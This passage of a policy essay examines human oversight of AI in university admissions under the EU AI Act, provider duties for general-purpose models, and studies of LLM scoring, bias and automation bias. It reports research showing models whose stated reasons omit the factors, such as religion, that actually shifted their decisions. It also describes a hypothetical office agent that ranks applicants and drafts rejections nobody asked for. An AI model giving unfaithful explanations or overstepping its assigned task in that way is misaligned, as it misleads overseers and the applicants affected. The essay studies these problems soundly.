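A university can have officers read all the files near the cut-off before it makes offers, so that a person compares Cleo with Dan. With 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places, the officers might read the 600 files ranked 701 to 1,300. GRADE's reviewers took 20 minutes for a full review. At that rate, reading the 600 files would take 200 hours, compared with about 3,300 for all 10,000.

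Bansal and colleagues offer some support for this approach in a study of claims that a school can check, such as an applicant's address or a sibling at the school. A school needs to check a claim only while it could still move the applicant across the cut-off. In their main simulation, this rule required 76 percent fewer checks than verifying every claim and always produced the same placements.

They also show that checking only the people about to receive places isn't enough. An applicant with a falsely high rank can push someone out in an early round and later lose the place, after the error has already affected admissions at other schools.

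Scores are harder to check than addresses because a score can be wrong by any amount. Ana, whose top foreign marks put her 8,400th, would cross the cut-off if someone read her transcript, but nothing about her rank suggests this. Reading files near the cut-off protects applicants whose scores are slightly wrong, but overriding those scores affects graduation least. If the model was right about Dan, admitting him instead of Cleo reduces the expected number of graduates by only 0.02. Finding applicants like Ana would require another method, such as reading a random sample of files from the lower ranks.

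In a central system, officers also don't know the cut-off until the matching has run, so they would have to start from last year's and allow a wide margin.

This design fits the wording of Article 14 well for applicants near the cut-off, where an override can change the result. But the Article covers "any particular situation", so officers also need the power to change the scores of applicants lower in the ranking.

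### Reserving places for staff to fill

Denmark's staff route shows how a university could keep some places out of the model's ranking, because the matching procedure handles the staff list separately from the grade list. When staff move an applicant up their own list, the person most directly at risk of losing a place is someone they have also assessed. The move can also affect who gets a place through the grade list, because staff-route applicants are on that list too.

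Reserving 200 of 1,000 places would move the cut-off on the score list from the 1,000th applicant to roughly the 800th. Applicants ranked between those two points would lose their places unless staff chose them. The university would at least have made that choice openly and in advance, without knowing who would lose. It would also have to pay staff to assess everyone who asked for an assessment. Ana would benefit only if she applied for one, and with such good grades she might see no need to.

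This is a weak way to comply with Article 14. A university could say it has decided "not to use" the system for those 200 places, but the model still ranks applicants for the other 800, and someone has to be able to override those scores.

### Adding places after appeals

Finland's *Laki yliopistolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2015), an amendment to the Universities Act, allows applicants to request a correction within 14 days of the results. The university may not change the result to the detriment of anyone it has already selected, so if Dan won his case, the programme would have to take four students.

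The grounds are narrow, though. The University of Helsinki's *Request for rectification* page tells applicants that the university corrects only its own errors, and that deserving "just a few more points" isn't a good argument. Ana's misread grades should count as an error, but Dan's illness might not unless the admission criteria required staff to consider it. A decision on a request takes one to two months.

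This design fits the word "reverse" most literally of the four, because an officer can reverse one rejection without taking a place from anyone. But it relies on applicants to complain, whereas under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect problems while the system is in use. Extra places also cost money, and a programme with limited laboratory space or clinical training may have few to add.

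In Ireland in 2020, students who were mistakenly given higher grades may have displaced other applicants from college places. The pandemic had prevented the usual school-leaving exams, so the government used a statistical model to help calculate grades, and the central admissions office allocated places from them. *Students mistakenly awarded higher grades may have 'squeezed out' others from college* (TheJournal.ie, 2020) reported that the code used students' two worst results outside the core subjects from an earlier exam, when it should have used their two best.

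The Irish government raised the grades of 6,100 students, and 485 applicants received new offers, according to a ministerial answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2020). The Irish Examiner's *Students who lost out on college places over grading errors* had reported that up to 450 new places would be needed. Some of the 485 would leave other courses, freeing places for further applicants, according to another answer (Oireachtas, 2020).

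But about 7,943 grades had been too high, according to The Irish Times' *Almost 8,000 higher Leaving Cert grades issued in error*. The government let them stand because the students weren't at fault. Norma Foley, the education minister, conceded that some students might have got places they wouldn't otherwise have had. An applicant they displaced could have had correct grades, leaving her no error to appeal. The education department's chief inspector believed few people were affected. He said the only remedy was to rerun the whole admissions process, which wasn't possible (RTÉ, 2020).

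### Correcting the error and running the ranking again

A full rerun protects these applicants too. Ireland did only a partial rerun. It put all the students' data through the corrected model, according to the Meath Chronicle's *6,100 Leaving Cert students have had grades increased today*, but didn't repeat the allocation of places.

Britain repeated its 2018 allocation of specialist medical training posts after finding wrong scores. The Royal College of Physicians' *Apology for an error affecting ST3 medical specialty recruitment* (2018) said that the "interlinked nature of the offers process" made it necessary to reset every candidate judged appointable. The college found the error on 3 May and promised new offers by 14 May. Up to 1,500 doctors had their offers withdrawn, and many had already made plans or found housing, according to HuffPost's *Hundreds Of Junior Doctors Have Job Offers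 Withdrawn After Recruitment 'Shambles'*. The college later reported that everyone with an original offer had been placed, though not necessarily in the same post, and that 39 others had received offers.

Finnish universities mixed the two approaches in 2023, after a data error treated some repeat applicants as first-time applicants. Unifi's *Universities to correct admission errors in spring 2023 joint application process* (2023) sets out the rules. Universities corrected any decision they hadn't yet published. They withdrew published offers in programmes such as medicine and law, where only first-time applicants could get in on their school certificates. In other programmes, they generally let wrongly admitted applicants keep their places and also offered places to those who should have been admitted.

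A university should do a trial run and look for errors before offers go out, when rerunning the model is easy, because it is very difficult afterwards. For systematic errors, a rerun is also fairer than an override, because if an officer corrects only Ana's grades, every other applicant from her school system stays near the bottom.

A rerun doesn't help Dan, however, because his low score doesn't come from a mistake in the data. Rerunning therefore fits the parts of Article 14 on detecting anomalies and stopping the system better than the power to override in a particular situation. If the university changes the model, all the scores may shift, and officers have to review any overrides they have already made.

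A university can combine these designs. It could correct systematic errors and rerun the ranking, then read the files near the cut-off and a sample of those below it before making offers. A few spare places would cover mistakes that applicants find later.

### Committees that rank by hand

Defenders of scores can reply that none of this is specific to machine learning. The British error was human, and the college still had to reset everyone. Any committee that ranks people for a fixed number of places faces the same dependence, so that dependence isn't in itself a reason to prefer committees.

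A score puts all the applicants in a fixed order before anyone has read a file. Without a score, a committee can form its order as it reads. When one member argues for Dan, another may have read Cleo's file and can argue for her. With a score, Cleo has a place by default, and the officer must justify changing an order that nobody had to justify. A plain grade average also ranks applicants in advance, but it has no hidden weights, and an officer has little to correct apart from wrong data.

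A complete order does make one safeguard easier. Software can immediately work out who would lose a place, so a provider could design it to open Cleo's file before the officer confirms Dan's new score. However, seeing whom they would displace might make officers reluctant to override at all. The safeguard would also cover only City's own list, because City's officer has no authority over Coast's ranking and probably can't find out that Eve will lose her place.

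## Who owes the oversight duty when the tool is a general-purpose AI system

Unless a provider knows that universities will use its software to rank applicants, it can't design the software to open Cleo's file before an officer confirms Dan's new score. The company behind a general chatbot may not know this. High-risk status depends on the purpose the provider intends, and a chatbot has no single purpose. An admissions officer can use the same chatbot to draft an email and to compare forty applicants.

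### Models and systems

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, from a system built on it. The system is a product, such as a chatbot, that combines the model with an interface and usually some standing instructions. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so a company that just licenses its model to others doesn't have to build oversight measures for admissions.

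Whatever its customers do with the model, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep documentation up to date under Article 53 and make it available to downstream providers, meaning those who build systems on the model. According to European Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), downstream providers need this documentation to integrate the model and meet their own obligations. The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of its training data, but not how well the model scores application essays.

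### How terms of use can decide who the provider is

The European Commission's draft guidelines also apply the intended-purpose test to general-purpose systems. If a company's usage policy, sales materials and other documents present its system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

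The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, however, that foreseeable misuse isn't in itself part of a system's intended purpose. So a company that clearly excludes admissions in all its materials doesn't become the provider of an admissions tool just because some admissions officers will ignore the exclusion.

The rule under which a university that repurposes an enrolment forecast can take on the provider's obligations, Article 25(1)(c), expressly includes general-purpose systems.

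If a chatbot company's terms do not exclude admissions, the company is the provider of a high-risk system and a university using the chatbot for admissions is the deployer. If the terms exclude admissions and the university uses the chatbot for them anyway, the university can become the provider. The company can therefore pass the oversight duty to its customers by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. It has a strong reason to do so, because a chatbot with no such exclusions would also need oversight measures for recruitment, credit scoring and asylum claims.

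OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 usage policies set conditions on sensitive uses in education instead of excluding them. OpenAI's October policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in education without human review. Anthropic's September policy listed admissions as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review the output, though only in consumer-facing products. On the Commission's reading, human review doesn't change what a system is for, so wording like this could leave the company as the provider of a high-risk system. A company might still exclude admissions in its contracts with European customers, but under the draft, those limits should be coherent across all its materials.

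### Three ways to use someone else's model

| Case | Provider | Deployer | Who must build the oversight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer pastes applications into a general chatbot | The chatbot company if its materials leave admissions open, otherwise possibly the university | The university, if the officer uses the chatbot under its authority | The provider, if there is one |
| A university configures a general-purpose system to score essays | Usually the university | The university | The university |
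| A vendor sells an admissions product built on another company's model | The vendor | The university | The vendor, which can assign some measures to the university |

### An officer with a chatbot

If the officer asks the chatbot which ten of her forty applicants deserve a full reading, she is having it evaluate the applicants, whereas translating a transcript would be preparatory work.

If the university gave its staff the chatbot, the university is the deployer. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition of a deployer, which makes an exception for personal non-professional activity. The exception doesn't cover an officer who uses her private account against the university's rules, because she is doing her job, but the university could still argue that it never had authority over that use.

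The provider is harder to identify if the chatbot's terms exclude admissions, because the answer then depends on whether one officer's prompt changes the system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a similar case, in which human resources staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the employer becomes a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The paper had support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in the answer, but the worry seems reasonable, since a university shouldn't need a conformity assessment every time an officer enters an ill-advised prompt.

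A high threshold also leaves a gap. If the company has excluded the use and the university hasn't changed the purpose, there is no high-risk system, and nobody has to build oversight measures for a tool that has just picked ten applicants out of forty. A regulator could reasonably distinguish one officer's experiment from a department's instruction to sort applications this way, because the department has chosen a purpose even if it never wrote any software. Schnurr also asks for guidance on cases between these two, where staff gradually come to depend on a system without anyone deciding that they should.

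The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should address cases where an admissions officer ranks applicants with a general-purpose AI system. Until they appear, a university would be wise either to forbid this use or to openly adopt a tool for it, because an officer who improvises a ranking has no oversight measures in place.

### A university that configures its own essay scorer

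A European university could copy Virginia Tech's idea without training a model. It would send each essay and a scoring guide to a general-purpose system, ask for a score from 1 to 12, and show the score to its staff. Schnurr describes an almost identical recruiting tool, which sends CVs and a job description to a general-purpose system and returns a ranked shortlist. The company that builds such a tool becomes the provider because it has given the general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even if the underlying system is technically unchanged.

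The university would therefore be both provider and deployer, and would owe the provider's duties, such as the conformity assessment, as well as the deployer's.

The result could differ if the chatbot company already sells the system for admissions. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that aren't yet high-risk, so the university would start as a deployer. It would become the provider if it made a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company didn't foresee in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. The company probably foresaw that a university would type a scoring guide into a box supplied for this, but probably not that it would add an analysis of applicants' interview videos.

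### A vendor with another company's model

A vendor that builds an admissions product on a licensed model and sells it under its own name is the provider, even though another company trained the model. The vendor can't refer the university to the model company for oversight measures.

A university can still become the provider by accident. Under Article 25(1)(a), a university that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, for example by adding its crest to the login page, can take over the provider's obligations. The parties may allocate those obligations differently by contract, so the university should check the contract before adding its crest.

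The vendor also has to manage changes in the model. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes prediction accuracy. If the original conformity assessment didn't allow for such a change, the vendor may need a new one. A vendor that plans for updates can define the assessment broadly, but it then has to show that the oversight measures would still work after an update.

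### When an agent does the sorting

An AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps with little supervision, can split admissions work into parts that each look harmless. One component might extract grades, another summarise essays and a third draft replies. The European Commission also applies its rule on split products to agents, so linked components count as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

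This doesn't settle what happens when nobody intended the high-risk purpose. Suppose a university gives a general office agent access to its application files, and a manager tells it to clear the backlog. The agent ranks the applicants and drafts rejections for the bottom half. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such systems because it assumes that somebody deliberately changed the purpose. A regulator could argue that the manager did so by assigning the backlog to the agent. That argument would be weaker if the agent had found the files while doing something else.

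### What the original company has to hand over

A university that becomes the provider needs help from the company that made the system. The Act's general aim is that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk ones (DATUREX, *Recital 85*, 2024). Under Article 25(2), the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must give the university the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access.

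The European Union's 2026 amendment made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the company must now provide technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing and validation. For example, if the company knows that its model tends to favour longer answers, it could have to disclose this to the provider of an essay scorer.

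But the amendment kept the exception in Article 25(2), under which the company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. That restriction can therefore make the university the provider and leave it without the cooperation a provider needs.

Article 25(4) may fill part of the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament negotiators had moved to extend the cooperation duties to suppliers of AI models. The amendment then added those suppliers to Article 25(4). Breaches of either paragraph can now lead to the same fines as breaches of Article 14.

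Article 25(4) has no exception for companies that forbid high-risk uses. Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a company could still owe cooperation under it. The wording favours the university, because the exception in Article 25(2) applies only to "this paragraph". Still, it would be odd if a customer could break its contract with a supplier and then require the supplier to sign a new one agreeing to help.

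Even a willing company may not know that a university needs its help, so the university will usually have to ask. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't appear to require whoever modifies a system to notify the original provider, and that a company with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do.

### Documenting a model the university cannot inspect

A university that uses a regression with a dozen weights could print the whole model on one page. If it uses a licensed language model instead, it can't see the weights or the training data, but as the provider it still has to document the system and declare that the system complies with the Act.

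Much of this work doesn't require seeing inside the model. The university could run the scorer on 2,000 old essays that two people have already marked, measure how often it differs from them by more than two points, and check whether it marks applicants writing in a second language more harshly. The university also controls the screen, the scoring guide and the readers' workload. The Act's list of technical documentation allows for pre-trained components from other companies, so a provider need not have built everything itself.

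Article 10 may be harder to satisfy. It requires systems that use trained models to be developed on data that meets certain quality criteria, and a university can't check whether text collected by another company meets them. For systems that involve no model training, the criteria apply only to the testing data. A university could argue that it trained nothing, so the criteria cover only its 2,000 test essays. That would make the duty manageable, but this exception seems to have been written for AI without trained models, and the essay scorer depends on one.

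Defenders of the Act's arrangement can reply that contracts and model documentation will give the university the information it can't find out itself. This is a good answer for a vendor with hundreds of customers, which can negotiate for test access and spread the cost of compliance. A single university has little influence over a global AI company, although a national purchasing body could negotiate for many universities at once. The Article 53 documentation describes the model in general, so it can't replace tests on the university's own applicants.

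The contract also has to fix the model version for the whole admissions round, or at least give the university enough notice to repeat its tests. If the company replaces the model in January, the autumn test results may no longer apply to the system that readers are using.

The university would get that stability by running an openly released model on its own computers. However, Article 53 exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty, so the university could have full access to the weights and still know little about the training data. Article 25(4) does require a written agreement with suppliers of openly released general-purpose models, but it is hard to see how this would work with a developer that lets anyone download its model.

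### Who supervises the provider

The 2026 amendment also changed who enforces these duties. The 2024 text, reproduced on the *EU AI Act* page for Article 75, gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The amendment gives the AI Office sole authority to enforce them for these systems, and for systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It makes exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not for education.

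The AI Office would supervise a chatbot company that offers its own model for admissions, while a national authority would supervise the university using it. National authorities still supervise a vendor that builds on an unrelated company's model and, most likely, a university that turns another company's system into an essay scorer.

The AI Office's new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, although the high-risk duties for admissions don't begin until December 2027. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, impose fines and act on complaints from individuals. If a national authority suspects that a chatbot company has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The answer to a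 February request could arrive in June, after many universities have sent out their decisions.

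## Whether a person can oversee a general-purpose AI system's assessment of people

Whoever turns out to be the provider must build a system that people can oversee. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. Such oversight is easiest to imagine with a trained score, which predicts one outcome on one scale and can come with a record of how accurate it was for past applicants.

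A general-purpose system has no such target, scale or record until somebody supplies them. If a university sends it an essay and a scoring guide, the guide's wording largely determines what the score measures. The system often gives reasons for the score, which may help an officer check it or may only make it more convincing. Few researchers have studied this in admissions, so most of the evidence comes from marking, hiring and medicine.

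### Knowing what the system gets wrong

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested whether a language model that marks well at one university also marks well at another. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's most accurate version on the rest.

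They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when two markers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The best result was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. By this measure, GPT-5.4 was the best single model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan. The mix of strong and weak work explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between those two universities, so Manchester Metropolitan could have learned very little from a successful test at Cambridge.

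Human markers also disagree with each other. In older British studies, two people's marks mostly correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. GPT-5.4's marks correlated at 0.67 with those of staff at Cambridge, but at the other two universities every model's correlation with staff was below 0.47.

Nobody could have picked the best instructions by reading them. Adding the university's full marking rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks out of 100 and didn't make either of the other two models more accurate. An instruction not to bunch the marks in the middle didn't help either.

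The models did bunch the marks, giving work that staff had marked at 70 or more about 12 marks too few on average, and work below 50 about 12 too many. This matters less when the university ranks applicants, because squeezing all the marks together doesn't change their order, than when it compares the marks with a fixed cut-off or a person's marks. Under a two-point rule like Virginia Tech's, bunching would send the best and worst essays to a second person, but not the middling ones.

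Asking several models is a weak check. The three models tested all erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. An officer who sees three models agree therefore learns little about whether they are right.

A new version of the same model can also change the scores. Purdue University, in Indiana, used GPT-5.2 to score about 1,200 applicants' statements for a summer research programme. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) compares these scores, out of 18, with those of two other OpenAI models. The three models typically differed by about two points or less on the strongest statements, but by four or more on those that GPT-5.2 scored below 10. Staff had calibrated the system with examples they had scored themselves, and found they had to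 revisit these examples when the model version changed.

An overseer can therefore know the system's limits if the university keeps the model version and instructions fixed and tests that exact combination on its own past applicants. Corsi and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and newer ones may well mark more accurately. But a university that switches to a newer model has to start a new record of the system's performance.

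### What the number means

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four openly released models to assess 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs. They had removed required qualifications from some résumés and added preferred ones to others, so they knew which version of each was stronger. When asked for a score out of 100, the models usually scored the stronger version higher.

However, the same score meant different things depending on the model. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the candidates it would shortlist from those it would reject. This cut-off ranged from 53 to 73 across models. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing from the résumé, yet the model still recommended shortlisting the candidate every time. An officer who assumed that 59.5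 meant the model had nearly rejected the candidate would have been mistaken.

Comparisons between candidates were worse. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The effect was so large in two of the models that they usually picked the weaker résumé when it came second. When the models chose from four résumés, they picked the strongest most often when it came last.

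If an admissions officer asks a chatbot which ten of her forty applicants deserve a full reading, the answer may depend partly on the order in which she pasted the files, and nothing on her screen would show it. Roy and colleagues didn't test lists of forty, but the problem probably persists in longer lists. Scoring each applicant separately avoids it.

Variation between repeated runs now looks like a smaller problem. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, with the setting that controls randomness at its minimum, and the marks barely changed. The degree class stayed the same for 87 to 99 percent of assignments, depending on the model. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had found weak consistency when five older models each scored 67 Italian student essays three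 times. Stable marks are easier to oversee, but a model can give the same wrong mark every time.

A person can therefore interpret a general-purpose system's score as they would a trained score, but only if the university scores applicants one at a time against a fixed guide and uses its own data to find out what a 60 tends to mean. Interpreting the accompanying reasons is a separate problem.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

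GRADE's developers calculated its comments on applicants' strengths and weaknesses from the model itself. A language model's explanation of a score is more text generated by the same model, which can be accurate but isn't guaranteed to describe what produced the score.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that changed a model's decisions without appearing in its reasons. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using 1,500 synthetic applications for the admissions task. Their method works like this:

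1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as religion or formal writing.
2. It produces two versions of each application that differ in one such factor.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. If the factor shifts decisions by more than chance would, the researchers check the cases where the decision flipped. They call the factor unstated if the reasons cite it in no more than 30 percent of them.

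In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. Its stated reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that flipped. In one pair, the model rejected the first version with the explanation that the applicant had too much debt relative to income. It approved the second version, which had the same debts, with the explanation that good credit outweighed them. Either explanation would have looked sensible to a loan officer who saw only that one.

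In the hiring task, the unstated effects mostly favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues also found unstated effects of writing formality and English proficiency, which could both matter to an applicant from abroad. However, the models' reasons did cite many other factors, so the method dropped those.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that interview rates differed clearly between groups when language models screened résumés, yet neither a keyword search nor an automated analysis found a single justification that mentioned race or gender. In one setting, asking the models to reason step by step made the difference disappear, but it returned when the instructions told them to be highly selective, as a university with 1,000 places for 10,000 applicants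 would be. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found mostly weak to moderate correlations, below 0.6, between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. A reviewer can therefore get some warning of bias from the reasoning, but an explanation that shows no bias is poor evidence that the decision was fair.

The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes, but they reported individual cases in which otherwise identical résumés scored 55 under one surname and 78 under another. They chose those cases after seeing the results,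 so some may be noise.

An application can still reveal the applicant's gender and income after the name is removed. In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) used simple models to predict applicants' gender, and whether their household income was above the median, from the text of 283,676 admissions essays. The predictions were fairly accurate. A language model that reads essays has access to the same clues.

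Defenders of these systems can fairly point out that people also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and that many scores come with no reasons at all. An explanation is also useful even if it had nothing to do with the score, because an officer can check its claims against the file. If it mentions three years of tutoring, the officer can look for them in the application.

But an officer can't learn from the explanation alone why an applicant got a particular score, so she can't do that part of interpretation. A provider could partly make up for this by letting her change one fact, such as the applicant's school, and rerun the assessment, as Arcuschin and colleagues did on a large scale.

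The distinction also matters to rejected applicants who can demand an explanation under the GDPR. If the university copied the model's paragraph into its letter, it might give them a false explanation.

### Wilson's hiring experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased recommendations when choosing between job candidates. They recruited 575 Americans online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. About four in ten said they had a little experience of hiring or managing staff.

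In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. The names and memberships on their résumés indicated that two were White and that the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him. So in every remaining round, the participant had picked either two White candidates and one of the others, or one White candidate and both of the others.

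Participants did the first round without AI. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. Some recommendations treated the groups equally, some moderately favoured one group, and some included only one group. Wilson and colleagues simulated all of them, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

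| Recommendations shown | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. When the system recommended only one group, participants resisted slightly but still followed its recommendations about 85 to 90 percent of the time.

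Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before the hiring task. The test, which employers use in bias training, uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate, for example, White people with high status. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect also concerned which group people preferred for which jobs, averaged over all the recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test made anyone less likely to follow the AI.

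Participants who said the system's recommendations weren't important to them could still be strongly influenced by them. Their choices shifted by about 4 percentage points when the system recommended only the group that fitted the stereotype for the job, but by about 49 points when it recommended only the other group. They seem to have resisted the bias when they recognised it. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

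Wilson and colleagues chose four qualified candidates of nearly equal quality for the experiment, so following the recommendation never meant taking a worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows that people let a system break ties in a biased way, but not that they accept advice they can see is wrong. This is still worrying for a selective university, because many of its decisions are close to ties.

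The recommendations also came without reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model's explanations would have made participants more or less critical. And the participants had nothing at stake. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study and the admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study deferred much less than these participants.

### Noticing over-reliance

A study of doctors provides better evidence about experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions on six invented cases. Those who got suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got correct ones, according to NEJM Clinician's *When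 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

So 20 hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from flawed AI advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it couldn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Automation bias can occur even when the suggestion attributed to AI is only a label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The review found no study that had tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

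Other studies of experts are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations in which doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors could question and examine the patient themselves, much as an officer can read the whole file.

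Moving from a trained score to a language model may affect staff's ability to recognise their own over-reliance less than critics fear, mainly because that ability was never dependable. Wilson's participants were poor judges of how much the recommendations affected them. A university can still warn its staff about over-reliance, as Article 14 suggests, but it would have to detect the problem from their decisions rather than their self-reports.

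### What a conversation offers that a score can't

Suppose a general-purpose system had assessed Ana and misread her foreign grades. It might have written that her average of 1.0, the best possible, was far below the required level. Any officer who knew the foreign scale would see the mistake at once, but could not detect it from a rank of 8,400 alone. An officer can also ask such a system where an applicant mentions an illness, or tell it to make the best case for someone it has rated poorly.

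Purdue tried part of this in its summer programme. GPT-5.2 scored each statement on six qualities and had to give points for and against each score, with short quotations from the statement. The programme coordinator then went through the applicants in order of score and flagged the promising ones. Staff had replaced phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" in the scoring guide with things a reader can observe, such as whether the applicant had applied for competitive opportunities. Aggarwal and colleagues report that this change made the scores more consistent and easier to verify.

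The coordinator finished in about four hours. If she looked at all 1,200 applicants, she averaged 12 seconds on each, compared with 14 seconds for GPT-5.2. Aggarwal and colleagues call human review "non-negotiable" and consider the quotations their most valuable design choice, because the coordinator could check a score without rereading the statement.

Checking quotations catches evidence that the model invented or misread, but not a strong passage that it left out, which is the mistake most likely to hurt someone with a low score. The models also disagreed most about low-scoring applicants, who came last in the coordinator's list. Purdue's experience shows that this kind of review is fast, but not that it works, because nobody formally compared the scores with human readers' scores or counted the errors the coordinator caught.

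The best test of whether quoted sources help comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone. They then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

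CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, and 66 percent of the time when they didn't. Checking the sources was therefore worthwhile, although they could also be misleading.

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
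| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged whether a source gave support, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources generously. Nobody saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the experiment can't show that citations made people more deferential than a bare answer would have.

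A rough comparison suggests that text may not be a more dangerous format than a numerical estimate. Chanda's physicians abandoned a correct answer in 3 percent of all decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts saw only a numerical AI estimate for tissue samples and abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. This is weak evidence because the two systems may have been wrong at different rates.

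*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which physicians used an AI system. Their performance clearly improved in two of the three, but physicians with AI didn't reliably do better than the AI alone. This supports the view that overrides do more harm than good, at least for tasks with a right answer.

Hiring and admissions still lack a comparable test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, calls for experiments that compare people working alone with people who see a language model's assessment. An experiment should also have the system argue against its own rating, which CORA didn't do. This might help an officer most, because it would point her to the passages that a confident assessment left out.

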